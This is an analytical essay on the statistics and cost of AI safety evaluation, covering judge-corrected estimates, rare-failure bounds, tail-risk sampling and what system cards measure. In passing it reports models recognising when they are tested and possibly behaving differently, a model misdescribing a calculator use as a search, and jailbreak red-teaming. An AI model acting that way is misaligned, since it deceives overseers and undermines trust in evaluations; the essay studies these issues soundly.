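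In the live test, Amazon wanted to choose among three versions of its search system but could not distinguish them using the judge's uncorrected scores. The corrected estimates, based on 100 human labels and 8,400 machine judgements, ranked the versions in the same order as a later experiment with customers. The best version increased daily sales by about 4%.

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) report a much larger saving. They compared five versions of a chatbot on 4,961 prompts. GPT-4.1 nano scored every answer, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, provided the scores they treated as correct. With GPT-5 scores for 5% of the prompts, their method put 99% of pairs of versions in the right order and cost one-fourteenth as much as having GPT-5 score every answer.

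This does not contradict the factor-of-two limit, because the saving is measured against labelling every answer. A small random sample of GPT-5 labels might also have ranked most pairs correctly. One of the five chatbots was deliberately unhelpful, which made some pairs easy to rank. The saving also depends on reusing labels. The expensive labels are all for one chatbot's answers, and the evaluator assumes that the judge errs in the same way on the other four. For each prompt, five cheap scores and a 5% chance of one expensive score cost on average 5.8 times as much as a single cheap score, while five expensive scores cost 80 times as much.

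That assumption failed for the unhelpful chatbot. The corrected judge overestimated its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg and Narayan detected the problem with a check that they recommend running on 50 to 200 labels from each new system. Checking four systems this way would reduce the 14-fold saving to about 10- to 12-fold.

The bigger uncertainty is whether the result would hold if people supplied the labels. A cheap OpenAI model may predict an expensive OpenAI model's scores better than it predicts a human expert's. In one of their analyses with 1,000 prompts and 5% labelled, about 90% of the variance came from having so few labels to correct the judge, so more machine scores would have barely improved the estimate.

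Adding a poor judge's scores to human labels can make an estimate less precise than using the labels alone. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) tests a way of adjusting a judge to match human ratings more closely. Before the adjustment, using the judge increased the effective sample size by 2% on one task and reduced it by 40% on another, which involved code. On the second task, 100 human labels combined with the judge's scores were therefore only as informative as 60 labels alone. The adjusted judge did better on both tasks, but the budget excluded the labels used to adjust it.

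### Very small samples

The tuned correction should ignore a useless judge, but only if the evaluator has enough human labels to estimate the judge's weight well. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) question whether a sample too small to give a reliable average can be trusted to assess the judge.

For normally distributed scores, they give an exact threshold. With n human labels and unlimited machine scores, the tuned correction improves on human labels alone only if the correlation between judge and human exceeds 1 / √(n − 2), which is about 0.35 with 10 labels, 0.24 with 20 and 0.10 with 100. The table shows the sample efficiency factors that follow from their variance formula.

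| Human labels | Useless judge (ρ² = 0) | Weak judge (ρ² = 0.175) | Good judge (ρ² = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 1.13 | 1.73 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 1.16 | 1.81 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.19 | 1.94 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.21 | 2.00 |

A useless judge therefore sets the evaluator back by the equivalent of only about one label. But with 10 labels, the weak judge from the 85% agreement example adds just half a label's worth of information.

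The correction can do worse on real data than the formula predicts. Mani and colleagues also used predictions about proteins that had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth, which is higher than the formula requires, but the correction reduced the error only when there were at least 10 labels.

The more serious problem is that the evaluator can underestimate the error. If the same labels are used to choose the weight and calculate the error, the standard formula always gives a smaller error than it would for human labels alone, even when the true error is larger. With 20 labels in the protein data, the resulting intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than the intervals from human labels alone.

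Mani and colleagues discuss a remedy that splits the labels in half, chooses the weight on one half and applies it to the other, then swaps the halves and averages the results. This removes the bias and makes the intervals more reliable, but with 20 labels it raises the minimum correlation from 0.24 to 0.35, because each weight now depends on only 10 labels.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system being compared. In the simulations, a judge with a ρ² of 0.4 made each human label worth about 1.6 labels without a judge, on average, and a judge with a ρ² of 0.6 made it worth about 2.3. With a ρ² of 0.2, the average gain was as low as 6% in some settings, which might not justify the work of setting up the judge.

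Judges can be more useful on small samples when the aim is to rank models. *DIAL* (2026) combines human comparisons of models with those of up to 21 judges. When there are very few human comparisons, a model may have won or lost every one it appears in, and the standard ranking method then can't give it a finite score. Starting from the judges' consensus solves this, and the resulting rankings remained accurate with few human comparisons. When the judges had also made few comparisons, their consensus became noisy, and letting the human comparisons update it worked better. An evaluator can reasonably use such a ranking to decide what to test next, but it would be weak support for a safety claim, because a few human comparisons are unlikely to reveal a bias that all the judges share.

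## Why rare failures cost the most to measure

Some failures matter even if they are very rare. A model that gives dangerous help once in 100,000 answers would do so about ten times a day on a service that handles a million requests daily. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that, at the current scale of use, events that developers never saw in testing are likely to become prominent after release. Ruling out rare failures takes far more labels than ruling out common ones, and using model judges saves a much smaller share of the cost.

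### The rule of three

Suppose people check n independent outputs and find no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about:

3 / n

Drug-safety specialists use this rule of three for side effects that nobody had during a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule back to 1975 in the medical literature.

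Supporting a claim of a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 labels without a single failure. Those labels cost $150,000 at $5 each, or about $1.2 million at the physician's price from earlier. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6, and the number of labels rises to 46,000.

Measuring a rare failure rate is even more expensive than putting an upper limit on it. A margin of error of 2 percentage points is fine for a 10% failure rate but useless for a rate of 0.1%, so the table uses a margin of one-fifth of the rate.

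| Failure rate | Clean labels to support "less than this" | Cost at $5 | Labels to measure it to within a fifth | Cost at $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | $150 | 864 | $4,320 |
| 1% | 300 | $1,500 | 9,500 | $47,500 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | $15,000 | 96,000 | $480,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | $150,000 | 960,000 | $4.8 million |

At low rates, that margin takes about 96 failures, however many outputs people have to read to find them.

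The cost estimates for supporting an upper limit on the failure rate hold only if the test finds no failures. A model that fails on average once in 20,000 outputs meets the 1-in-10,000 standard, but it has only a 22% chance of producing 30,000 outputs without a failure. An evaluator who planned in advance to allow one failure would need about 47,000 labels.

The rule also assumes that raters notice every failure. When a trial finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If raters miss a fifth of failures, 30,000 clean labels support only the claim that the failure rate is less than 1 in 8,000.

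The outputs must be independent too. Sampling 100 answers to each of 300 prompts gives 30,000 outputs, but if failures depend mostly on the prompt, the evaluator has learned about only 300 cases. The upper limit on the share of bad prompts would then be 1%.

### Intervals when failures are few

The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, breaks down when failures are few. The standard error comes from the measured failure rate, so if that rate is zero, the interval has no width, as Bowyer and colleagues point out. They recommend the Wilson interval instead, which for a measured rate p̂ and z = 1.96 is:

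[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

The table shows what each method gives for 1,000 labels. It also includes the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact probabilities.

| Failures found | Usual interval | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.38% | 0% to 0.37% |
| 1 | −0.10% to 0.30% | 0.02% to 0.56% | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 5 | 0.06% to 0.94% | 0.21% to 1.17% | 0.16% to 1.16% |

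With no failures, the upper limits are slightly above the rule of three's 0.30% because these intervals also allow for error on the low side.

For rare failures, the number of failures matters more than the number of items. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a test with 1,000 labels will find no failures 37% of the time, so the usual "95%" interval will miss the true rate at least that often. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, the usual interval still contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 items, but they drew the true rates evenly from 0 to 100%, so few were close to zero.

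Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a simple Bayesian interval, and consider the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide in practice. For a safety claim, erring toward a wider interval seems reasonable, and the two methods give nearly the same upper limits here.

### Ten failures in 10,000 outputs

Suppose that 10 of a model's 10,000 outputs are harmful, a rate of 0.1%. A model judge catches 90% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

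| | Harmful | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,890 | 9,891 |

Counting every flag as a failure gives a failure rate of 1.09%, about 11 times the true rate. Correcting this estimate with the judge's error rates is risky. If the evaluator believes the judge wrongly flags 0.9% of acceptable outputs when it actually flags 1%, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a failure rate of 0.21%, about twice the true one.

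*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, which estimates how often users see content that breaks its rules. When 0.1% of views are of such content, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false.

People can review all 109 flagged outputs for $545, which removes the false alarms and confirms nine failures. The tenth is somewhere among the 9,891 unflagged outputs. Labelling a random 1,000 of those costs another $5,000 and will miss it about 90% of the time. If the sample contains no failures, the rule of three implies that up to 0.3% of the unflagged outputs could still be harmful, which is three times the true overall rate and would mean about 30 missed failures instead of one. With the nine confirmed failures, the overall rate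 could be as high as 0.39%.

An evaluator who ignored the judge and labelled 1,109 randomly chosen outputs would get an upper limit of 0.27% after finding no failures, or 0.43% after finding one. The judge therefore has almost no effect on the upper limit. But it finds nine real failures that the developer can study, whereas random labelling would find about one.

The judge agrees with the truth on 99% of outputs, but a judge that never flagged anything would agree on 99.9%. Its squared correlation with the truth is very low:

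ρ² = (0.0009 − 0.001 × 0.0109)² / (0.001 × 0.999 × 0.0109 × 0.989) ≈ 0.07

With prediction-powered inference, 1,000 randomly chosen human labels would therefore be worth only about 1,080.

Choosing which outputs people label helps much more. If a machine score costs a cent, the active-selection formula from Angelopoulos and colleagues gives a human labeling rate of 100% for flagged outputs and about 4% for the rest. Labeling at these rates would achieve a given average error for less than a fifth of the cost of using human labels alone.

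But that calculation assumes the evaluator already knows how rarely the judge misses a failure. Labelling four percent of the unflagged outputs gives about 380 labels, and finding no failures among them would still allow a failure rate of 0.8% across the unflagged outputs. Minimising the average error is therefore a poor way to establish an upper limit on that rate, because doing so requires paying people to read many unflagged outputs.

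### Testing more of the risky inputs

Evaluators can also look for failures by testing more of the inputs that seem likely to cause them. Importance sampling corrects for this deliberate imbalance by weighting each result:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ yᵢ × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if the model fails on input xᵢ and 0 otherwise, P is the input's probability in normal use, and Q is its probability in the test.

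Suppose risky prompts make up 1% of traffic and cause 90% of failures, and the overall failure rate is again 0.1%. A random sample of 2,000 prompts would contain about two failures. If half the sample came from the risky group, the sample would contain about 90 failures, enough to measure that group's failure rate well. But in estimating the overall rate, a failure on an ordinary prompt would count 99 times as much as one on a risky prompt, so finding one would roughly double the estimate.

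Online platforms have used this method for years. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) explains how YouTube applied it to videos that break its rules. At Pinterest, sampling by both risk score and number of views raised the share of violations in the sample 6- to 11-fold, according to Dobi and colleagues.

Weighting risky items too heavily can make an estimate less precise. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, Dobi and colleagues found that weighting by the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, and weighting by its square narrowed it by roughly another 15%. Weighting by its fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the score itself, because a few items then dominated the estimate.

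The savings also depend on how concentrated the failures are. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. On one problem, 82% of a small OpenAI model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Their method uses a first round of tests to find which values tend to cause failures, then samples those values more often. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer model runs than random sampling for the same precision. More often it needed 2 to 17 times fewer, and when failures were spread widely it saved almost nothing.

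Maths problems are a favourable case because a program can check every answer and the evaluator can list every input. As with active selection, every input also needs some chance of being chosen, so Kim and colleagues mixed in some ordinary random sampling. An evaluator who tests only the topics that seem dangerous won't detect failures elsewhere, and the confidence interval won't account for them.

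### Making a rare failure common

A model can answer a prompt safely thousands of times and then give a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using its most likely wording, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

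A fine-tuned model judged these answers, and its errors could matter at this scale. If it had wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 safe answers, it would have produced at least one false alarm on 63% of requests. The true false-alarm rate was probably lower, at least for Olmo-3-7B, since the judge flagged a harmful answer on only 17.9% of that model's requests.

To avoid sampling so many answers, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activations to make it less safe and sampled from this altered version. They then weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. This method matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and devotes more of the sampling to partly written answers that seem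 to be heading towards a failure.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, study failures that safety training has made rare. Their method reverses and exaggerates the changes that the training made to the model's word probabilities until failures are common. It measures the failure rate there, along with how quickly the logarithm of that rate is changing, and extrapolates back to the safe model:

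estimated rate = amplified rate × e^(−slope × distance)

In the main example, 124 of the amplified model's 1,024 outputs (12%) failed, and the safe model was 5.5 steps away. If the slope were 1.5 per step (an illustrative figure), the estimate would be 0.12 × e^(−8.25), or about 1 in 32,000. A slope 10% steeper would cut that estimate by more than half.

Even with that sensitivity, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method used up to about 1,000 labelled outputs to estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000, where direct measurement can require hundreds of thousands. At $5 a label, 1,000 labels would cost $5,000 and 300,000 would cost $1.5 million. However, the evaluator needs the model from both before and after safety training, with full word probabilities for each, and outsiders rarely have these for commercial models.

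### Forecasting from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a set of test queries to a larger number of queries. They start with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if no test query has produced a failure, some will have a higher elicitation probability than others.

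They find that −log(−log p) tends to rise linearly with log n, where p is the highest elicitation probability expected among n queries. They fit the line to the ten riskiest test queries and extend it to larger n. In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in queries reduces the magnitude of log p by a third.

| Number of queries | Riskiest query's chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
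| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |

A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly find no failures here, yet the forecast warns of a query that would fail fairly often.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 34% of forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. A tenfold error is tolerable for deciding what to investigate, but it could easily reverse a conclusion that a model meets a 1-in-10,000 standard.

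Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a developer can calculate from the model's word probabilities without buying labels. Measuring the same harm in other wordings requires sampling many answers to each query. If people scored 100 answers to each of 1,000 queries, the labels would cost $500,000, so Jones and colleagues searched for keywords instead.

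The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, but forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would span six.

### Test inputs and real use

These limits and estimates apply only to the kinds of input that the evaluator sampled. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes getting closer to real use by replaying users' recent conversations and having the new model write the next reply. Across several GPT-5-series releases, the median forecast of how often a kind of misbehaviour would occur was off by a factor of 1.5.

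Some forecast errors were much larger. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that GPT-5.4 sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator but presented this as a search. This happened in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, 21 times the forecast rate. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which replaying more conversations would not have fixed.

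Another advantage of replayed conversations is that they don't look like tests. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of conventional test records as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, even 30,000 clean labels from a conventional test could be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

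Replaying conversations does not solve the problem of rarity. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million of them. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for the oversampling.

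Outside evaluators don't have these private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. In a companion analysis, OpenAI found that 95% of failure rates measured on WildChat were within about a factor of 11 of the rates in real use. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but not to support a precise limit on a failure rate.

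### Ordinary users and determined attackers

A low average failure rate can hide a complete lack of protection against attack. *SCARCE* (2026) models a system's users as a mostly harmless population with a small share η of attackers. If the system fails on a share a of attackers' messages and a share b of everyone else's, the overall failure rate is:

η × a + (1 − η) × b

If attackers send 1 in 20,000 messages and every attack succeeds, the overall failure rate could still be close to 1 in 20,000, which would meet a standard of 1 in 10,000. The evaluator could measure the success rate of attacks separately by testing only attacks, but the result would then depend on the testers' skill and effort, as it does in red-teaming.

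Attackers can also keep trying. If each independent attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 30,000 attempts have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, by the same calculation as the rule of three. At a cent per attempt, the attacker would spend $300, while an evaluator who wanted to show that the rate was no higher than 1 in 10,000 would spend $150,000 on labels. An attacker who learned from failures would probably need far fewer attempts.

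## How budgets shape which safety properties are measured

Showing that one kind of failure occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 outputs takes $150,000 of labels. The same money could measure about 34 kinds of more common failure to within 2 percentage points, and an approaching release date makes it tempting to measure those instead. The evidence only partly supports the conclusion that budgets decide which dangers anyone measures.

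### The selection argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Evaluators have limited money, expert time and days before a release.
2. An informative result costs far more for some safety properties than for others.
3. Evaluators choose the tests that give the most information for their cost.
4. Evaluation therefore leans towards properties that software can score.

Buying the cheaper test first can make sense. Suppose an automated test costs $5,000 and has a 1% chance of changing the decision to release a model, while an uplift trial costs $300,000 and has a 20% chance. Per dollar, the automated test is three times as likely to change the decision, so it is the better first purchase. But the tenth automated test probably adds less than the first, because it overlaps with the other nine. Once an additional automated test has less than a 0.33% chance of changing the decision,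 the trial is the better purchase.

The rule misleads evaluators who judge information by precision alone, because a few biologists' opinions may be better evidence of whether a model is dangerous than a very precise refusal rate.

A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the company may omit "high-effort" investigations, such as uplift trials, for some models that do not push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. This policy is sensible if earlier models were tested thoroughly, but it would be a poor one if improvements that each seemed too small to justify a trial added up over several models.

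### What eight properties would cost to measure

The table gives rough costs for measuring eight properties with people, using prices from earlier sections. They leave out set-up, computing and laboratory space.

| Property | Human input | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | Crowd raters label 864 answers | $1,600 |
| Cyber capability | Professionals attempt 30 two-day tasks, three times each | $216,000 |
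| Biological uplift | Novices do laboratory work with and without AI | $145,000–$862,000 |
| Deception in agent work | Engineers read 864 logs | $93,000 |
| Persuasion | About 3,100 people read a model's arguments or a control text | $13,000 |
| Effects of long use on users | 1,000 people use a chatbot for four weeks | $240,000 |
| Harms in less-resourced languages | Language specialists label 864 answers | $3,100 per language |
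| Sabotage | Experts build realistic tests and investigate the model's actions | No sound estimate |

The deception figure is based on 68 minutes per log at $95 an hour. The persuasion trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of people who accept a claim, and each participant would spend 15 minutes on it. Participants in the long-use study would spend half an hour a day. The budgets for both studies use Prolific's recommended pay of $12 an hour and include its fee for companies. The language specialists would earn $30 an hour and spend 5 minutes on each answer, and the same fee would apply.

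The cost of measuring different safety properties varies by a factor of more than 100, which strongly supports the second premise. But persuasion and less-resourced languages are surprisingly cheap to test, so if developers rarely test them on people, cost is unlikely to be the reason.

The first premise is much weaker for large developers' budgets. Measuring the seven priced properties costs about $840,000 in total, assuming one language and the middle estimate for the uplift trial ($274,000). Mercor pays its contractors nearly five times that total each day, and most of its revenue comes from the companies that build large models. Even if set-up and laboratory costs tripled the total, a leading developer could afford it for every major release.

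Cost differences can also affect how precisely evaluators measure a single property. Anthropic tested how its Fable 5.1 model handles messages about suicide and self-harm. Without the instructions that the company adds in its own app, the model responded harmlessly to 99.30% of single messages (±0.34 points). In longer conversations with a simulated user, it behaved appropriately from start to finish in 60% of cases (±14 points).

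If these are ordinary 95% margins, the first result is about as precise as one from 2,300 independent messages, and the second is only as precise as one from 47 conversations. The second result is much less precise but more relevant, because the longer conversations are closer to how a distressed person might use a chatbot.

A model can generate more conversations cheaply, but Anthropic's policy experts write the specifications for the simulated users. Narrowing the margin of error to 2 percentage points would take about 2,300 independent conversations. If each needed its own scenario, and an expert paid $95 an hour took two hours to write it, the scenarios would cost about $437,000. Reusing scenarios is cheaper but does little to show how the model would handle new ones. Anthropic's new test of influence operations, for example, runs 16 scenarios ten times each.

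### What developers' system cards rely on

The next table summarises the evidence for each property. It draws mainly on the Mythos 5.1 card and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from September.

| Property | Main evidence | Part played by people |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | Large prompt sets and simulated users | Experts write scenarios and review transcripts |
| Cyber capability | Automated tests | Experts assess capability and attack the safeguards |
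| Biological uplift | Automated tests and expert exercises | Experts work with the model and rate the results |
| Deception in agent work | Staged tasks, such as one with a broken search tool | Outside organisations run further alignment tests |
| Persuasion | Simulated influence campaigns | No human targets |
| Effects of long use on users | Simulated mental-health conversations | Experts review transcripts |
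| Harms in less-resourced languages | Refusal tests in seven major languages | No separate human study |
| Sabotage | Automated audits and staged covert tasks | Outside organisations run further alignment tests |

The biology evaluations come closest to a human trial. To evaluate Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired five biologists with specialists in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Independent experts could not reliably distinguish the plans of teams with a plant-disease specialist from those of teams with a general microbiologist. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought they could not have completed the task without the model.

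The exercise has grown since then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from November's Mythos 5.2 card for two scenarios with 16 participants each. If everyone worked the full 16 hours on each scenario, the exercise took 512 hours and would have cost about $49,000 at $95 an hour. Anthropic was willing to pay for this even though automated biology tests cost far less, which is evidence against a simple version of the third premise.

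All the teams in the Mythos 5.1 exercise had the model. For Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the previous model tested. Such estimates can be badly wrong, as METR found when it asked developers how much AI had sped them up. Adding a second group of the same size without the model would cost about $49,000 more and give direct evidence of how much the model helps, although 16 people per scenario could detect only a large effect.

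Human evaluation can also reveal problems that automated scores miss. In Anthropic's evaluation, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test where the average expert scored 0.221. Yet biologists who worked with the model rated its helpfulness at a median of only 2 out of 4. Reviewers found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and quantities that turned out to be guesses.

Anthropic also plans to drop a cheap biology test that checks whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past gene-synthesis companies' screening. The test is easy to score and has appeared in several system cards, but Anthropic doubts that the scores are a good guide to whether the designs would work. The automatic grader might reject valid approaches and accept designs that would not function.

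Automation is easier to defend for cyber capability because it requires less expert opinion. A program can check whether an attack encrypted a directory or sent data to another computer. Developers still pay people to look for weaknesses in the safeguards. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. At $95 an hour, that work would cost about $7,000. The earlier bounty for Anthropic's classifiers attracted about 64 times as many hours.

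OpenAI says "intensive automated red-teaming" found universal jailbreaks, which it used to improve the safeguards for GPT-5.6. People still contribute to its refusal tests, since some of the most challenging requests come from human red-teamers and others from real use. A test can therefore depend heavily on earlier human work even if people do little in each new run.

The clearest gap is in measuring persuasion. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training could run an influence campaign, and the score was in the range associated with one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated and models were approaching the maximum score. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again reported results from a simulated influence campaign.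 Researchers can still use the test to compare models, but not to establish how many real people the models would persuade.

OpenAI seems to give persuasion lower priority than biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, the three tracked categories in the capability sections of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

Developers evaluate the effects of long use in a similar way. OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), lists a mental-health benchmark and tests with simulated users. Policy experts who read simulated conversations for Anthropic noticed that Mythos 5.1 sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping, and the company changed its app's instructions in response. This work is valuable, but it cannot show whether someone becomes lonelier or more dependent after a month with a chatbot, because a simulated user exists only within the conversation.

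Anthropic's harmful-request tests cover Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. All seven have tens of millions of speakers, so good results in them are weak evidence about languages with little written material online. Adding 20 of these languages would cost about $62,000, plus set-up, on the assumptions above. Recruiting qualified raters for all of them might be harder than funding the work.

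### Tests that cost has shaped

METR's time-horizon work is an example of cost influencing what a test contains. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes Kwa and colleagues as saying that very few of their tasks punish single mistakes, in part to reduce the expected cost of human baselines.

Avoiding tasks that one careless command can ruin can save money, because METR needs successful human attempts to time a task. Suppose a contractor earns $100 an hour and an attempt takes ten hours. If half of attempts succeed, each usable time costs $2,000. If only a fifth succeed, the cost rises to $5,000, though the increase is smaller if people fail early.

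Leaving out such tasks matters for safety because real agents can make irreversible mistakes. A model that usually repairs a database but occasionally deletes it might do well on forgiving tasks and still be a bad choice for the job. Witkin also points out that METR chose tasks that software can score, which tends to exclude work that requires judging what a good result would be. But Witkin's conclusion that METR's graph can't be saved goes too far. A test of forgiving tasks can still track progress on those tasks, as long as readers don't assume the results apply to unforgiving ones.

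Cost also affects which success rate METR reports. Someone who wanted to rely on an agent unsupervised might care about the length of task it completes 99% of the time. METR explains that measuring this accurately would take many more tasks, which would have to be very short and so would be harder to design and time. Broken tasks would also matter more. If one task in 100 were impossible and a model failed 1% of the rest, its measured failure rate would be about 2%.

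METR does not have the capacity to test every model. On its results page, it named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon, and warned readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models. It prioritizes evaluations that inform assessments of risks from autonomous AI, which is a reasonable way to ration its work. But readers could easily take a missing result to mean that nobody considered the model worth testing.

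Cheap tests can still be very useful. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and delivered its first findings four days later. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version without its external biological filters rarely refused requests to help evade DNA screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with all safeguards had refused throughout, so the finding concerned a backup layer. Still, a slow trial would probably have produced results too late to help fix it.

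### Explanations other than money

Large developers could afford every priced study in the table, so something other than cost must explain most of the gaps in their testing. Lack of time is a strong candidate. Anthropic published the Mythos 5.1 card on September 1 and the Opus 5.5 card on September 22, so a four-week user study begun at the first release would still have been running at the second. OpenAI published cards or updates on September 3, October 7 and November 17, which would also leave little time to recruit people, follow them for a month and analyse the results.

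Some decisions are made much faster. In an announcement about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that internal tests over "the past few days" and expert assessments had led it to conclude the previous night that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Only tests that give results within days can inform such a decision.

If time were the main constraint, developers would run slow studies after release and publish them later. Anthropic could include them in its risk reports, which it already publishes on a separate schedule from its models. A series of delayed studies of persuasion and prolonged use would support this explanation. If developers had a year to study a property and still didn't, the release deadline was probably not the reason.

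A shortage of experts probably matters most for evaluating biological and chemical risks. Anthropic's higher threshold for these risks depends on whether a model could replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, and testing this properly requires those same specialists. In the Mythos 5.1 tests, two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0 out of 4 for usefulness. Another chemist would help to resolve the disagreement and would cost only about $1,500 for two days at $95 an hour, so money is unlikely to be the obstacle. It might be harder to find a chemist who has the right knowledge and whom the developer trusts.

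Evaluators could test whether the shortage of qualified people is due to budget or supply by offering higher pay. If doubling the pay quickly brought in twice as many qualified people, the cause would be budget. Supply would be the better explanation if the same few people kept appearing on every developer's panel.

Outside evaluators also depend on access. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, plus a small number of its own tests. Its later summary for Mythos 5.2 (METR, 2026) refers readers to a separate assessment of AI research at Anthropic, which used much more internal information. Access seems to have changed what METR could investigate, although that assessment may also have taken more staff time. A cleaner test would be to give an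 evaluator more access without more money and see whether it measured anything new.

Developers may run tests that they don't publish, so the contents lists of system cards can make measurement look narrower than it is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on what the company redacts. An outside auditor with a confidential list of every test could determine how much of the apparent gap in testing is due to unpublished tests.

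Competition could have a similar effect to a tight budget. A developer that spends two months on a trial may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if both can easily afford it. Developers also have a reason to measure coding and office work, since customers buy models for those tasks. If competition is the main problem, developers would run slow safety studies if a rule made all their competitors do the same. If they still produced nothing informative under such a rule, the main problem would be something else.

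More money would not help much if nobody knows how to design a valid test. This is a particular problem for sabotage and deception, because models can recognise when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an automated judge found signs of such awareness influencing Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of its behavioural audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Running ten times as many audits would make the score more precise but would not answer that question.

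METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes highly realistic simulations as a possible solution but says it is unclear whether they are feasible. Anthropic's risk report addresses sabotage with a series of linked claims about models' abilities, training and safeguards, and lists among the limitations that models may recognize tests without being detected. Such an argument may be the best available substitute for direct measurement, but readers can't check it by counting labels.

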